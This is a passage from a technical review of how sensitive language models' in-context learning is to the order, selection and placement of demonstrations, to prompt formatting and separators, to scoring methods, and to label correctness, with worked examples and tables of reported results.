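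For each task, Li and colleagues drew *M* = 10 sets of demonstrations, put each set in *P* = 10 orders, and measured accuracy on 500 queries. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy with set *i* in order *j*. Then

$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \operatorname{std}(a_{i,1}, \ldots, a_{i,P})$$

$$\text{selection sensitivity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} \operatorname{std}(a_{1,j}, \ldots, a_{M,j})$$

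Researchers measure order sensitivity by reordering a fixed set of demonstrations, and selection sensitivity by changing the set while keeping the order fixed. Putting different sets in "the same order" requires a common starting point, so for classification, Li and colleagues sorted each set by label and then alphabetically, and applied the same shuffle to every sorted set.

A small invented example has two sets and three orders:

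| Accuracy | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Standard deviation across orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 70% | 80% | 90% | 8.2 |
| Set B | 60% | 70% | 80% | 8.2 |
| Standard deviation across sets | 5 | 5 | 5 | |

In set A, the accuracies differ from their mean of 80 by −10, 0 and 10. The squares of these differences average 66.7, whose square root is 8.2. Set B gives the same result, so order sensitivity is 8.2 points. In each column, the two accuracies are 5 points above and below their mean, so selection sensitivity is 5 points. Order matters more than selection here, and the ratio of selection to order is 0.61. These are population standard deviations; the sample version, which divides by one less than the number of values, would give 10 for order and 7.1 for selection. With ten sets and ten orders, both versions give the same ratio.

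In the real experiments, order sensitivity averaged about 2.0 points and selection sensitivity about 2.3. Selection sensitivity was 46% higher than order sensitivity on open-ended tasks and 9% higher on classification. Larger models in a family usually varied less, although Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters varied more than the versions with 1 and 3 billion.

GPT-5-nano, the only commercial model in the test, had an order sensitivity of 2.3 points and a selection sensitivity of 2.0. Its ratio of selection to order sensitivity was the lowest, at 0.85. Li and colleagues describe it as apparently the most sensitive to order, but this is true only relative to selection. Llama 3 8B and two small DeepSeek models had higher order sensitivity, at 2.8 to 3.6 points.

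Chance would produce some of a two-point spread even if all orders were equally good in the long run. If exactly one of two orders gives the right answer on 50 of the 500 queries, and chance decides which one each time, their accuracies will typically differ by about 1.4 points. Chance also adds to the measured selection sensitivity, so comparing it with the spread across orders is more informative than looking at either figure alone.

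*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), by contrast, treats the effect of order as minor and models only which demonstrations are in the prompt. On text classification and linear regression, the standard deviation of the loss, a measure of the model's error, across random orders was about 11% of its average. Because loss can change with the model's probabilities even when its predictions stay the same, the 11% can't be converted directly into points of accuracy.

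### Standard deviations and ranges

The 2.0-point figure from 2025 is a standard deviation, which describes how far a typical order lies from the average. The 39.1-point figure from 2021 is a range, the best order (93.4%) minus the worst (54.3%). Set A in the example above has a range of 20 points but a standard deviation of 8.2.

The range of accuracies also tends to widen as an experimenter tries more orders, because each new order may be the best or the worst yet. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 3.1 standard deviations for 10 orders and 3.9 for 24. With a standard deviation of 2.0 points, that is about 6 points for 10 orders and 8 points for 24.

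The difference between 39 points and eight doesn't show how much models have improved, because the two studies measured different things. Zhao and colleagues picked out a striking case from one model and one task, with four demonstrations, while Li and colleagues averaged over many models and tasks, with 8 to 28 demonstrations. The models of 2021 also differed greatly from one another. When Lu and colleagues varied both the set and the order of the demonstrations, the standard deviation on SST-2 was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 and 0.6 for the largest.

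### Prompts with many demonstrations

Lu and colleagues found that adding demonstrations raised GPT-2's accuracy but did not reliably reduce how much it varied with their order. They concluded that order sensitivity was probably a fundamental problem regardless of the number of demonstrations. But GPT-2 could hold only about a thousand tokens, which limited how many demonstrations would fit. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) used far more, mostly with models of about 7 billion weights. On their classification tasks, shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10.

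This robustness holds only for random orders. Bertsch and colleagues also grouped the demonstrations by label. On Clinic-150, a task with 151 labels, grouping made little difference in short prompts but lowered the score of a version of Llama-2 by 25.7 points at 1,169 demonstrations. A random shuffle of so many demonstrations will practically never group them by label, so tests with random orders can't detect the problem. In a prompt with two positive and two negative demonstrations, by contrast, 8 of the 24 possible orders group them by label. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the model needs to process examples with different labels close to one another.

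On reasoning tasks, order may matter more as demonstrations are added. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, used demonstrations that contain a worked solution as well as an answer, and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across five random orders of the same demonstrations. It was low on classification tasks with many demonstrations, as in earlier work, but grew with the number of demonstrations on mathematics and on questions about detective stories.

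Chung and colleagues then repeated the test with newly sampled demonstrations, and say that the same trends appeared. Their figures, in percentage points, are less regular than that:

| Model and task | 16 demonstrations | 32 | 64 | Most tested (90 for geometry, 128 for number theory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |
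| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Only Qwen2.5-14B shows a steady rise in spread, and Qwen3-14B shows none. A standard deviation computed from five orders is also a rough estimate, typically off by about a third. The results suggest that the spread does not shrink on reasoning tasks as it does on classification, but the evidence that it generally grows is weaker.

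The content of the demonstrations also affected the spread. When Llama-3.1-8B received solutions it had written itself, the standard deviation on geometry was only 0.7 to 1.6 points and average accuracy was higher, even though Chung and colleagues deliberately chose solutions with wrong answers. They suggest that a model can follow its own style of reasoning more easily.

### Moving the whole block of demonstrations

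An experimenter can also move the demonstrations together to another part of the prompt without changing their order. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, did this with five demonstrations, ten models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights, and eight tasks. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, which contains general instructions, followed by the user's message. They put the demonstrations at the start or end of the system prompt, at the start of the user's message, or at the end of that message, after the query.

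Two measures help show how the position of the demonstrations affects a model's answers. Accuracy change is the accuracy with demonstrations minus the zero-shot accuracy. Prediction change is the share of answers that differ from those given when the block of demonstrations is in its usual place, at the start of the user's message. If moving the block turns 15 of 100 answers from right to wrong and another 15 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same but prediction change is 30%. On AGNews, moving the block changed up to 45.5% of the answers of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

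On MMLU, the average accuracy of the ten models was:

| Position of the demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 33.6% |
| Start of the system prompt | 68.9% |
| End of the system prompt | 69.5% |
| Start of the user's message, before the query | 68.7% |
| End of the user's message, after the query | 45.2% |

Cobbina and Zhou conclude that demonstrations work best early in the prompt, though with exceptions. Their MMLU results support only the narrower claim that demonstrations work significantly worse after the query than before it. The three positions before the query differ by less than a point on average, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The zero-shot score is also surprisingly low for a four-option test, on which guessing would give 25%, so some of the 35-point gain may come from demonstrations teaching the models to answer in the expected form.

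The drop may occur because a transformer can't use later text when it processes a token. If the demonstrations come after the query, the model processes the query without them, and only later positions can combine the two. The text just before the model's answer is also then a demonstration rather than the query.

The best position for the demonstrations varied. Small models mostly did best with them in the system prompt, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did best with them at the start of the user's message. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this Llama model did better with the demonstrations after the query than at the very start of the prompt.

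### The first and last demonstrations

In *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of order sensitivity inside the model. They ran all 120 orders of five demonstrations with the same query and recorded the state at the last position after the last layer, from which the model computes its logits. The states of prompts with the same first demonstration tended to cluster together, as did those of prompts with the same last demonstration, though less strongly. Swapping demonstrations in the middle changed the state less.

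Pham and colleagues attribute the role of the first demonstration to the rule that positions can't draw on later text. Every later position can draw on the first demonstration, which itself depends on nothing else in the prompt. They tested this explanation by training small transformers with and without the rule. The beginning of the text had an unusually strong influence only in the models with the rule. The influence of the end also depended on how the model encoded position, and they don't have a full explanation for it.

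They also prove that, under idealised conditions, two prompts that share their first token converge to the same state as the number of layers grows. The proof explains less than it seems to, because many models start every prompt with the same special token. For those models, the result would imply that all prompts converge, whichever demonstration comes first.

Recency bias is compatible with a strong influence from the first demonstration. The distance between two states shows how much the model's output may differ, but not which label it will favour. Changing the first demonstration could have a large effect on a model that still favours the last demonstration's label.

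Some models also contain components that counteract recency bias. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three base models with 3 to 4 billion weights that classified sentences using arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". In one of them, Qwen3-4B, about two dozen attention heads lowered the score of whichever label had appeared most recently. When Gao and Gao disabled these heads, the model favoured the most recent label. Its average preference for the correct label also nearly tripled, so the heads reduce the bias but also make the model less confident in the correct label. Heads like these could explain why some newer models show little recency bias, or even the opposite bias.

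### Searching for a good order

Four demonstrations have 24 possible orders, eight have 40,320, and sixteen have about 21 trillion. Testing every order soon becomes impossible, so search methods either test a sample of them or use a rule to predict which ones should work.

Li and colleagues sampled 128 random orders of the demonstrations, tested each on 1,000 labelled development examples, and kept the best. For classification, the chosen order reached 99% of the test accuracy of the best order in the sample, and sampling 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach 98%. Open-ended tasks needed 64 to 100 orders to reach 95%. About 250 development examples worked nearly as well as 1,000.

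These percentages make the search look more effective than it is. If an average order scores 80% and the best scores 84%, picking an order at random already achieves 95% of the best accuracy on average. The best order for GSM8K also did no better than an average one on MATH, a set of competition problems, and vice versa.

Pham and colleagues used their clusters to shorten the search. Choosing and ordering four demonstrations from a pool of six gives 360 possible prompts. Their method tries each of the six in first place and fills the other places at random, which leaves six prompts. For each query, it picks the prompt that makes the model most confident. Averaged over six tasks, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 85.0% with random prompts, 88.3% with the full search of 360 and 89.6% with the short one. A smaller model, Phi-2, scored 58.3%, 66.6% and 64.6% respectively. The short search can beat the full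 one only because the model is sometimes confident in a wrong answer, and searching more prompts gives more chances to pick one that causes this.

Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, used labelled data to learn which orders are promising. Their method rests on the Plackett–Luce distribution, which gives each demonstration a score *θ* and fills the prompt one place at a time. The probability of an order *π* is

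$$P(\pi) = \prod_{r=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\theta_{\pi_r}}}{\sum_{j \in R_r} e^{\theta_j}}$$

where $\pi_r$ is the demonstration in place *r* and $R_r$ contains those not yet placed. Suppose $e^{\theta}$ is 2 for demonstration A and 1 for B and C. A comes first with probability 2/4, and B then comes second with probability 1/2, so the order A, B, C has probability 0.25. The order C, B, A has probability 1/4 × 1/3, or about 0.08.

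All scores start equal. The method samples a batch of orders, measures their accuracy on labelled training examples, keeps the best 20%, and adjusts the scores to make those orders more likely. After several rounds, it samples a few final orders and picks the one that performs best on separate validation data. A single set of scores can't represent a rule such as "B should come second, but only if A comes first", so one version combines four Plackett–Luce distributions.

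For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average accuracy on five classification tasks was:

| Method | 4 demonstrations | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 70.7% | 73.1% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Best of the same number of random orders | 73.3% | 75.9% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| Four Plackett–Luce distributions | 73.5% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 79.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from testing different orders, even randomly chosen ones. Learning which orders to test adds 0.2 points with four demonstrations, where random sampling can cover most of the 24 possible orders, and 1 to 2 points with more demonstrations. The method also works for mathematics problems, which have no fixed list of labels. It needs labelled data and a new search for each task, and Batorski and Swoboda tested it only on models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

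They also report better results than with LocalE and GlobalE, but they describe both methods as favouring confident, low-entropy predictions. In the original methods, Lu and colleagues chose the orders with the highest entropy. If the later experiments favoured low entropy, as described, they didn't test the original methods. Pham and colleagues pick the most confident prompt and similarly credit Lu and colleagues with that rule.

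Chung and colleagues' method for ordering demonstrations needs no labelled test data. A separate model turns each demonstration into a vector, so an order becomes a path through the vectors. The method looks for a path with short steps and no sharp turns, on the theory that a prompt should move gradually between ideas, as a textbook does. With 128 demonstrations, smoother paths were associated with higher accuracy across three kinds of mathematics problem (the correlation between curvature and accuracy was −0.55).

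As a control, Chung and colleagues arranged the same demonstrations so that neighbours were still similar but the path turned sharply. GPT-5.2's accuracy on geometry was:

| Order | 16 demonstrations | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| Smooth path | 80.4% | 78.3% | 76.8% | 75.1% |
| Sharply turning path | 72.7% | 73.9% | 76.3% | 74.5% |

With GPT-5.2, the smooth path beat the sharply turning one at every prompt length, but its lead fell from 7.7 points with 16 demonstrations to 0.6 with 128. With Qwen3-14B on the same task, the lead grew from 0.2 points to 2.5. The GPT-5.2 result doesn't fit Chung and colleagues' argument that order generally matters more in longer prompts.

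## Format and wording of the prompt

A change of format preserves meaning if a reader would understand the prompt in the same way before and after it. Examples are changes to separators, spacing, line breaks, capitals and the numbering style in a list of options. These two versions of the sentiment prompt differ only in format:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
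Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

```
INPUT - Subpar acting. || SENTIMENT - Negative
INPUT - Beautiful film. || SENTIMENT - Positive
INPUT - Amazing. || SENTIMENT -
```

Replacing "Positive" with "Good" would change the content, because the model has different associations with the two words. Adding an instruction such as "Classify the film review" would also change the content. Field names are a borderline case, because using "Review" instead of "Input" leaves the task the same but indicates the kind of text that follows. Min and colleagues use "format" more broadly, to include the pairing of each input with a label.

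### Sampling equivalent formats

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, made the main early measurement of how much format matters. They treat a format as a series of fields joined by a spacing string. Each field has a name, a separator and a slot for text. They generate equivalent formats by replacing the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style with other common ones, without changing the words in the field names. Some restrictions keep the results natural. For example, a line break can't follow a field name if the fields share a line.

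They applied each format to all the demonstrations and the query, and kept the demonstrations and their order fixed. They measured the spread, which is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst.

Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each tested with ten random formats, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for Llama-2-13B. Both figures would probably rise with more formats, because the spread is the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

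A single formatting change could have a large effect on accuracy. In a task with four kinds of stereotype to identify, replacing the colon after each field name with a space raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would give 25%, so the colons must have pushed the model towards wrong answers. Changing the field names from all capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4% in another task, and changing them from only an initial capital to all capitals raised it from 37.2% to 44.1% in a third.

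These effects followed no simple rule. Sclar and colleagues made two single changes to a format in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, the rate expected if the three accuracies were in random order. This makes it hard to improve a format through a series of small changes. A good format for one model was often a poor one for another. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led the other by at least two points with one format, switching to a second format gave the other model a lead of at least two points 14% of the time.

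Testing hundreds of formats in full is expensive, so Sclar and colleagues also developed a search method, FormatSpread, to estimate the best and worst accuracy:

1. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its likely accuracy.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Test the format with the highest value on a small batch of new examples, and update its distribution.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone, then spend the other half looking for the worst format in the same way.

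Testing each of 320 formats on 1,000 examples would take 320,000 tests. With 51,200 tests, about a sixth as many, the method estimated the spread to within one point of its true value. Dividing the same number of tests evenly among the formats gave an estimate within four points. On GPT-3.5, the method found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

### The character between demonstrations

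Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates one demonstration from the next. They tried 30 options, including a line break, a comma and "&". The spreads, in percentage points, were:

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
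| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are just as sensitive as smaller ones. This is true of CommonsenseQA, but the larger Llama model varied less than the smaller one on the other two benchmarks.

Replacing a line break with "?" or "&" is a harsher change than most of those in the 2023 study, because it can obscure where a demonstration ends. Su and colleagues tried to compensate by adding a line to the prompt that named the separator. This raised average accuracy, by 14.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, but didn't reliably narrow the gap between the best and worst separators, although they describe it as an improvement in robustness. For Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, the gap grew from 29 points to 46, because accuracy rose much more with the best separators than with the worst.

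### Methods for reducing sensitivity to format

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several remedies on eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion weights. They used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, two demonstrations per prompt, and ten formats that varied in much the same ways as those of Sclar and colleagues. The baseline was the same prompt without any remedy.

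| Method | Spread compared with the baseline | Accuracy compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Smaller for 6 of 8 models | Higher for all 8 |
| Template ensembles (average the label probabilities over several formats) | Smaller for 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Fine-tuning on examples in varied formats | Smaller for 1 of 8, larger for 1 | Much higher |

The success of batch calibration suggests that part of the format effect is a shift towards one label, like the biases from the mix and order of the demonstrations. But batch calibration again did poorly with skewed test labels. Its performance dropped more than any other method's, to below the baseline, when Seleznyov and colleagues drew 90% of the test examples from one class.

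A single bad format can make a template ensemble fail. If three formats give "Positive" probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.05, the average is 0.40, so the ensemble answers "Negative" although two of the three formats favour "Positive". A majority vote would give "Positive". It also needs only the written answers, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

A fourth method, sensitivity-aware decoding, penalises answers whose probability varies when random tokens in the input change. Its predictions ranked last in quality.

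Fine-tuning improved accuracy mainly because it gave the model labelled examples of the tasks. When the training data came from elsewhere, accuracy fell below the baseline. Su and colleagues likewise report that fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B with random separators did not help. But the MMLU score of the version they fine-tuned with ordinary separators varied by only about one point, so little sensitivity was left to remove.

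Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, had more success with training on several templates per task. They trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others from unseen kinds of task. They scored the answers with Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The best approach overall, and one of the simplest, was to use only one template in each training batch. With this approach, Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.363 on the worst template, compared with 0.210 when it was trained on a single template per dataset. Mixing all the templates for an example in one batch worked less well, apparently because the templates pulled many of the model's weights in opposite directions.

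Prompting with four demonstrations and no training was competitive with training only for Qwen3-8B, the strongest base model. It scored 0.660 on average and 0.469 at worst, compared with 0.673 and up to 0.485 for the best training methods. The gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40% to 57% of performance across the methods. The templates also differed in wording, and Rouge-L penalises correct answers worded differently from the reference, so the gap doesn't measure sensitivity to format alone.

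### Layout and descriptions in translation prompts

In *Large Language Models Might Not Care What You Are Saying*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether it helps to tell a model why its demonstrations were chosen. For each sentence to translate, they could pick two demonstrations with similar words and two with similar syntax. The plain prompt listed the four. The new layout put a description above each pair, such as "Examples with similar words", and a translation instruction above the query.

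Accurate descriptions improved the translations of two models with about 7 billion weights, XGLM and Alpaca. But the improvement mostly remained when Tang and colleagues swapped the descriptions, replaced "similar" with "different", or inserted random nouns, as in "similar nobody". Removing one or both descriptions reduced the improvement in most cases. Tang and colleagues conclude that the layout mattered more than the meaning of the descriptions.

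The layout changes more than the format, because it also adds words, including an instruction. The descriptions also contained little that a translator would need. An instruction about the task itself could strongly affect a model's predictions even if the reason given for choosing an example does not.

Tang and colleagues then tried the random nouns on nine other datasets, most of them tests of reasoning. When the demonstrations included worked reasoning, the new layout did as well as or better than the plain one in 25 of 27 comparisons on three small models. On GPT-3.5, the layout made little difference. This suggests the more capable model could ignore meaningless descriptions, but it doesn't support the broader claim that models are more sensitive to layout than to meaning.

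### Which parts of a demonstration the query draws on

The template may matter because the model uses its words and punctuation to store information about the demonstrations. Bai, Huang and colleagues divided each demonstration into template tokens, stopwords, content tokens and the label in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2026). In "Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative", the template tokens are "Input:" and "Sentiment:", the content tokens are "Subpar acting", and the full stop counts as a stopword.

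They let the model process four demonstrations normally, but then prevented the query from attending to one type of token. The labels always remained visible. Average accuracy on six classification tasks was:

| Model | Nothing hidden | Content hidden | Stopwords hidden | Template hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7% | 66.9% | 68.2% | 37.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.6% | 72.3% | 70.7% | 40.1% |
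| Mistral 7B | 80.2% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 57.4% |

Hiding the content from the query made little difference, but the content can still reach the query indirectly. "Sentiment:" comes after "Subpar acting", so the model can store information about the review at "Sentiment:", where the query can pick it up. To test this, Bai and colleagues deleted the content from the prompt altogether. Accuracy was 5.5 to 17.9 points lower than when they only hid it from the query, so the template positions must have stored some information from the content.

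Deleting the template reduced accuracy to 0%, but this result is less informative because the prompt no longer ended with a cue to give a label. Accuracy recovered when the researchers restored the final token.

They also changed the template's words. They swapped the names of the input and answer fields, replaced them with the same random strings in every demonstration, or used different random strings each time:

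| Model | Normal template | Names swapped | Same random strings | Different random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 52.6% | 38.8% |
| Llama 7B | 74.8% | 49.8% | 15.5% | 11.6% |
| Llama 13B | 70.4% | 63.7% | 49.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 33B | 81.6% | 73.2% | 68.2% | 64.2% |

The meaning of the field names and their repetition both helped, but by very different amounts. Repetition may help because it marks corresponding places in the demonstrations and the query.

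Most of these models date from 2023, and the effect was much smaller in the newer Gemma 3 4B. On three tasks, Gemma averaged 81.4% with the template hidden and 85.6% with the content hidden. Newer models may therefore not depend as heavily on template tokens as the earlier ones did.

### Errors in scoring

Some apparent sensitivity to format comes from the way researchers score answers. A model may reply "Option B" to one template and "The answer is (B)" to another, and a program that looks for an exact string will mark one of them wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such errors account for much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and compared conventional scoring with a judge, a second language model that decides whether an answer means the same as the reference answer.

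On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates with conventional scoring. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 28 points to 0.5. It also made the ranking of four open models much more consistent across templates, raising the average correlation from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, the conventional program could already recognise equivalent expressions, and switching to a judge made little difference.

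For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities of the answer options rather than matching text. Seleznyov and colleagues, however, found that comparing probabilities was the more stable method. Their results for the same Gemma model appear to contradict those of Hua and colleagues:

| Standard deviation across formats, Gemma 2 9B | Comparing probabilities | Scoring the written answer |
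|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues, no demonstrations | 28 points | 0.5 points (judge) |
| Seleznyov and colleagues, two demonstrations | 1.5 points | 16 points (exact match) |

The difference probably comes from the prompts and the scoring methods. Some of Hua and colleagues' templates ask for a full sentence, such as "I have chosen option [choice]", so the probabilities of the options immediately after the prompt may be a poor guide to the answer. Seleznyov and colleagues' demonstrations show the model exactly what should come next, which makes the probabilities more meaningful, but exact-match scoring still fails if the model adds a few words. In both studies, the scoring method better suited to the prompt found a much smaller effect.

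Scoring can't explain all of the format sensitivity in the earlier work. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored answers by comparing label probabilities, and their prompts contained demonstrations. Under this scoring, 11% of single format changes moved accuracy by at least five points. When they instead checked whether the written answer began with the correct text, the share was 24%.

The 45.6-point spread in accuracy that Su and colleagues measured for GPT-4o is more doubtful. They had to extract the model's answers from written text, and they replaced the original extraction program because it failed. Accuracy was 33.0% with "?" as the separator and 48.9% with ":", but between 61.0% and 78.6% with the other 28 separators. The two low scores could reflect wrong answers or answers that the new program still couldn't read.

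Models used as judges are also sensitive to their prompts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two models with two equivalent sets of instructions for choosing the better of two responses. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both sets for 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so for 7. The test was very small, and choosing the better response is harder than comparing an answer with a reference. When Hua and colleagues replaced their judge with another model on ARC-Challenge, the results hardly changed.

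### Effects that remain with better scoring

Stable average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues asked people to mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, answers were right with some templates and wrong with others. The share was 14% on ARC-Challenge and 48% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. But the templates differed in wording as well as format, and the MATH templates also used different demonstrations.

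Changing the type of question has a larger effect. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, and had a panel of three models judge the free-form answers. GLM4-9B answered only 12.1% of the items correctly in all four forms. Training on all four raised this to 19.6%. But the forms are not equally difficult. A model can get a true-or-false question right half the time by guessing, and open questions lack the options that might have prompted the right answer.

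The best evidence on the effect of format alone comes from Seleznyov and colleagues' comparison of label probabilities. For models with 1 to 9 billion weights, the standard deviation of accuracy across ten formats was 1.5 to 4.5 points. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the gap between the best and worst formats would typically be about 5 to 14 points.

Larger models varied less. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. On some tasks, the two larger models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points. A majority vote over several formats reduced their average spreads to 2.8 and 1.8 points, but it required running the model once for each format.

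## What the labels contribute

The label in a demonstration shows a model one of the answers the task allows and which answer belongs with that input. Researchers separate these two kinds of information by changing the labels. Random labels test whether the labels need to be correct. Unrelated labels, such as "foo" and "bar", test whether a model can learn an input-label mapping when the label words have nothing to do with the task. Flipped labels test whether it can reverse a mapping it has already learned.

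For the sentiment prompt, the possibilities are:

| Labels | "Subpar acting" | "Beautiful film" | Answer to "Amazing" from the demonstrations | Answer from the semantic prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Negative | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Random | Either | Either | No reliable answer | Positive |
| Unrelated | foo | bar | bar | None |
| Flipped | Positive | Negative | Negative | Positive |

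With correct labels, a model gives the right answer whether it learns from the demonstrations or relies on its semantic prior, so its accuracy doesn't show which it did. Researchers disagree partly because some treat a result about random labels as if it also settled what models can do with unrelated or flipped labels.

### Random labels

Min and colleagues ran the best-known test of random labels. They used six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights and 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice. They compared prompts containing 16 correctly labeled demonstrations with prompts containing 16 demonstrations labeled at random from the possible labels, and with prompts containing no demonstrations. They ran the two largest models, one of them GPT-3, on only six of the datasets.

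The paper's count of 12 models includes each model twice, once for each of two prediction methods. The direct method, which is the usual one, picks the most probable label after the query. The channel method puts the label first and picks the label that makes the query most probable.

Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points of macro-F1 on classification and 1.7 points of accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On nine of the datasets, Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did significantly better than with no demonstrations. On multiple-choice questions, it kept 97% of the improvement from correctly labeled demonstrations.

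Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated corpus, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most comparisons. When they replaced the labels with random English words, the direct method lost 5 to 16 points compared with random choices from the task's real labels. The channel method lost at most 2 points, probably because it doesn't require the model to produce a label. This experiment did not test whether a model can learn a new mapping, because Min and colleagues paired the words with the inputs at random. Demonstrations with only inputs or only labels were no better overall than no demonstrations.

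Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means picking up the input-label mapping from the demonstrations, language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt. They also offered a broader definition, under which a model learns if it adapts to the kind of input, the label space and the format. They reported exceptions, such as a financial news dataset on which GPT-J lost nearly 14 points with random labels.

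Random labels also preserve much of the information in the demonstrations. In a task with two labels, half of them are still correct on average. They also normally show the model all the possible labels, whereas Liu drove accuracy to almost zero by using identical labels. Bayesian accounts propose that demonstrations mainly help a model identify a task it already knows. If so, they can do this even when some labels are wrong.

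### Differences between datasets

Averages over many datasets can hide large effects on some of them. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments on 17 classification datasets and proposed two measures of how much the labels matter. On one hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was up to 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones.

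Label-correctness sensitivity is the slope of a straight line fitted to accuracy as the share of correct labels changes:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

Here *s* is the share of demonstrations with correct labels, and $\beta_1$ is the sensitivity. In Yoo and colleagues' own setup, the sensitivity averaged up to 0.309, so accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels they corrupted. At that rate, accuracy falls by about 15 points when half the labels are wrong and 31 when all of them are. The sensitivity for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero, where wrong labels helped a little, to 0.815 for the hate speech dataset.

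The ground-truth label effect ratio, or GLER, measures how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{zero-shot}}}$$

where *A* is accuracy. Suppose a model scores 80% with correct labels, 74% with random labels and 60% zero-shot. Demonstrations with correct labels add 20 points, and 6 of those points disappear when the labels are random. The ratio is 6/20, or 0.3, so the other 70% of the benefit doesn't need correct labels.

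The ratio is less informative when demonstrations barely help. Scores of 62% with correct labels, 61% with random labels and 60% with no demonstrations give a ratio of 0.5, although correct labels add only one point over random ones. Yoo and colleagues also cap the ratio at 1. If the model in the first example scored 55% with random labels, the formula would give 1.25, and the cap would hide that the model did worse with random labels than with no demonstrations.

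Several experimental choices help explain why Yoo and colleagues' results differ so much from those of Min and colleagues. Min and colleagues varied the share of correct labels on only five datasets, using the channel method for classification. Yoo and colleagues mainly used the direct method, which they found more sensitive to wrong labels, and they measured accuracy rather than macro-F1. Sensitivity also depended on whether the model could do the task. On datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1, the models struggled to classify the inputs even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not make performance much worse. Including such datasets in an average makes correct labels look less important.

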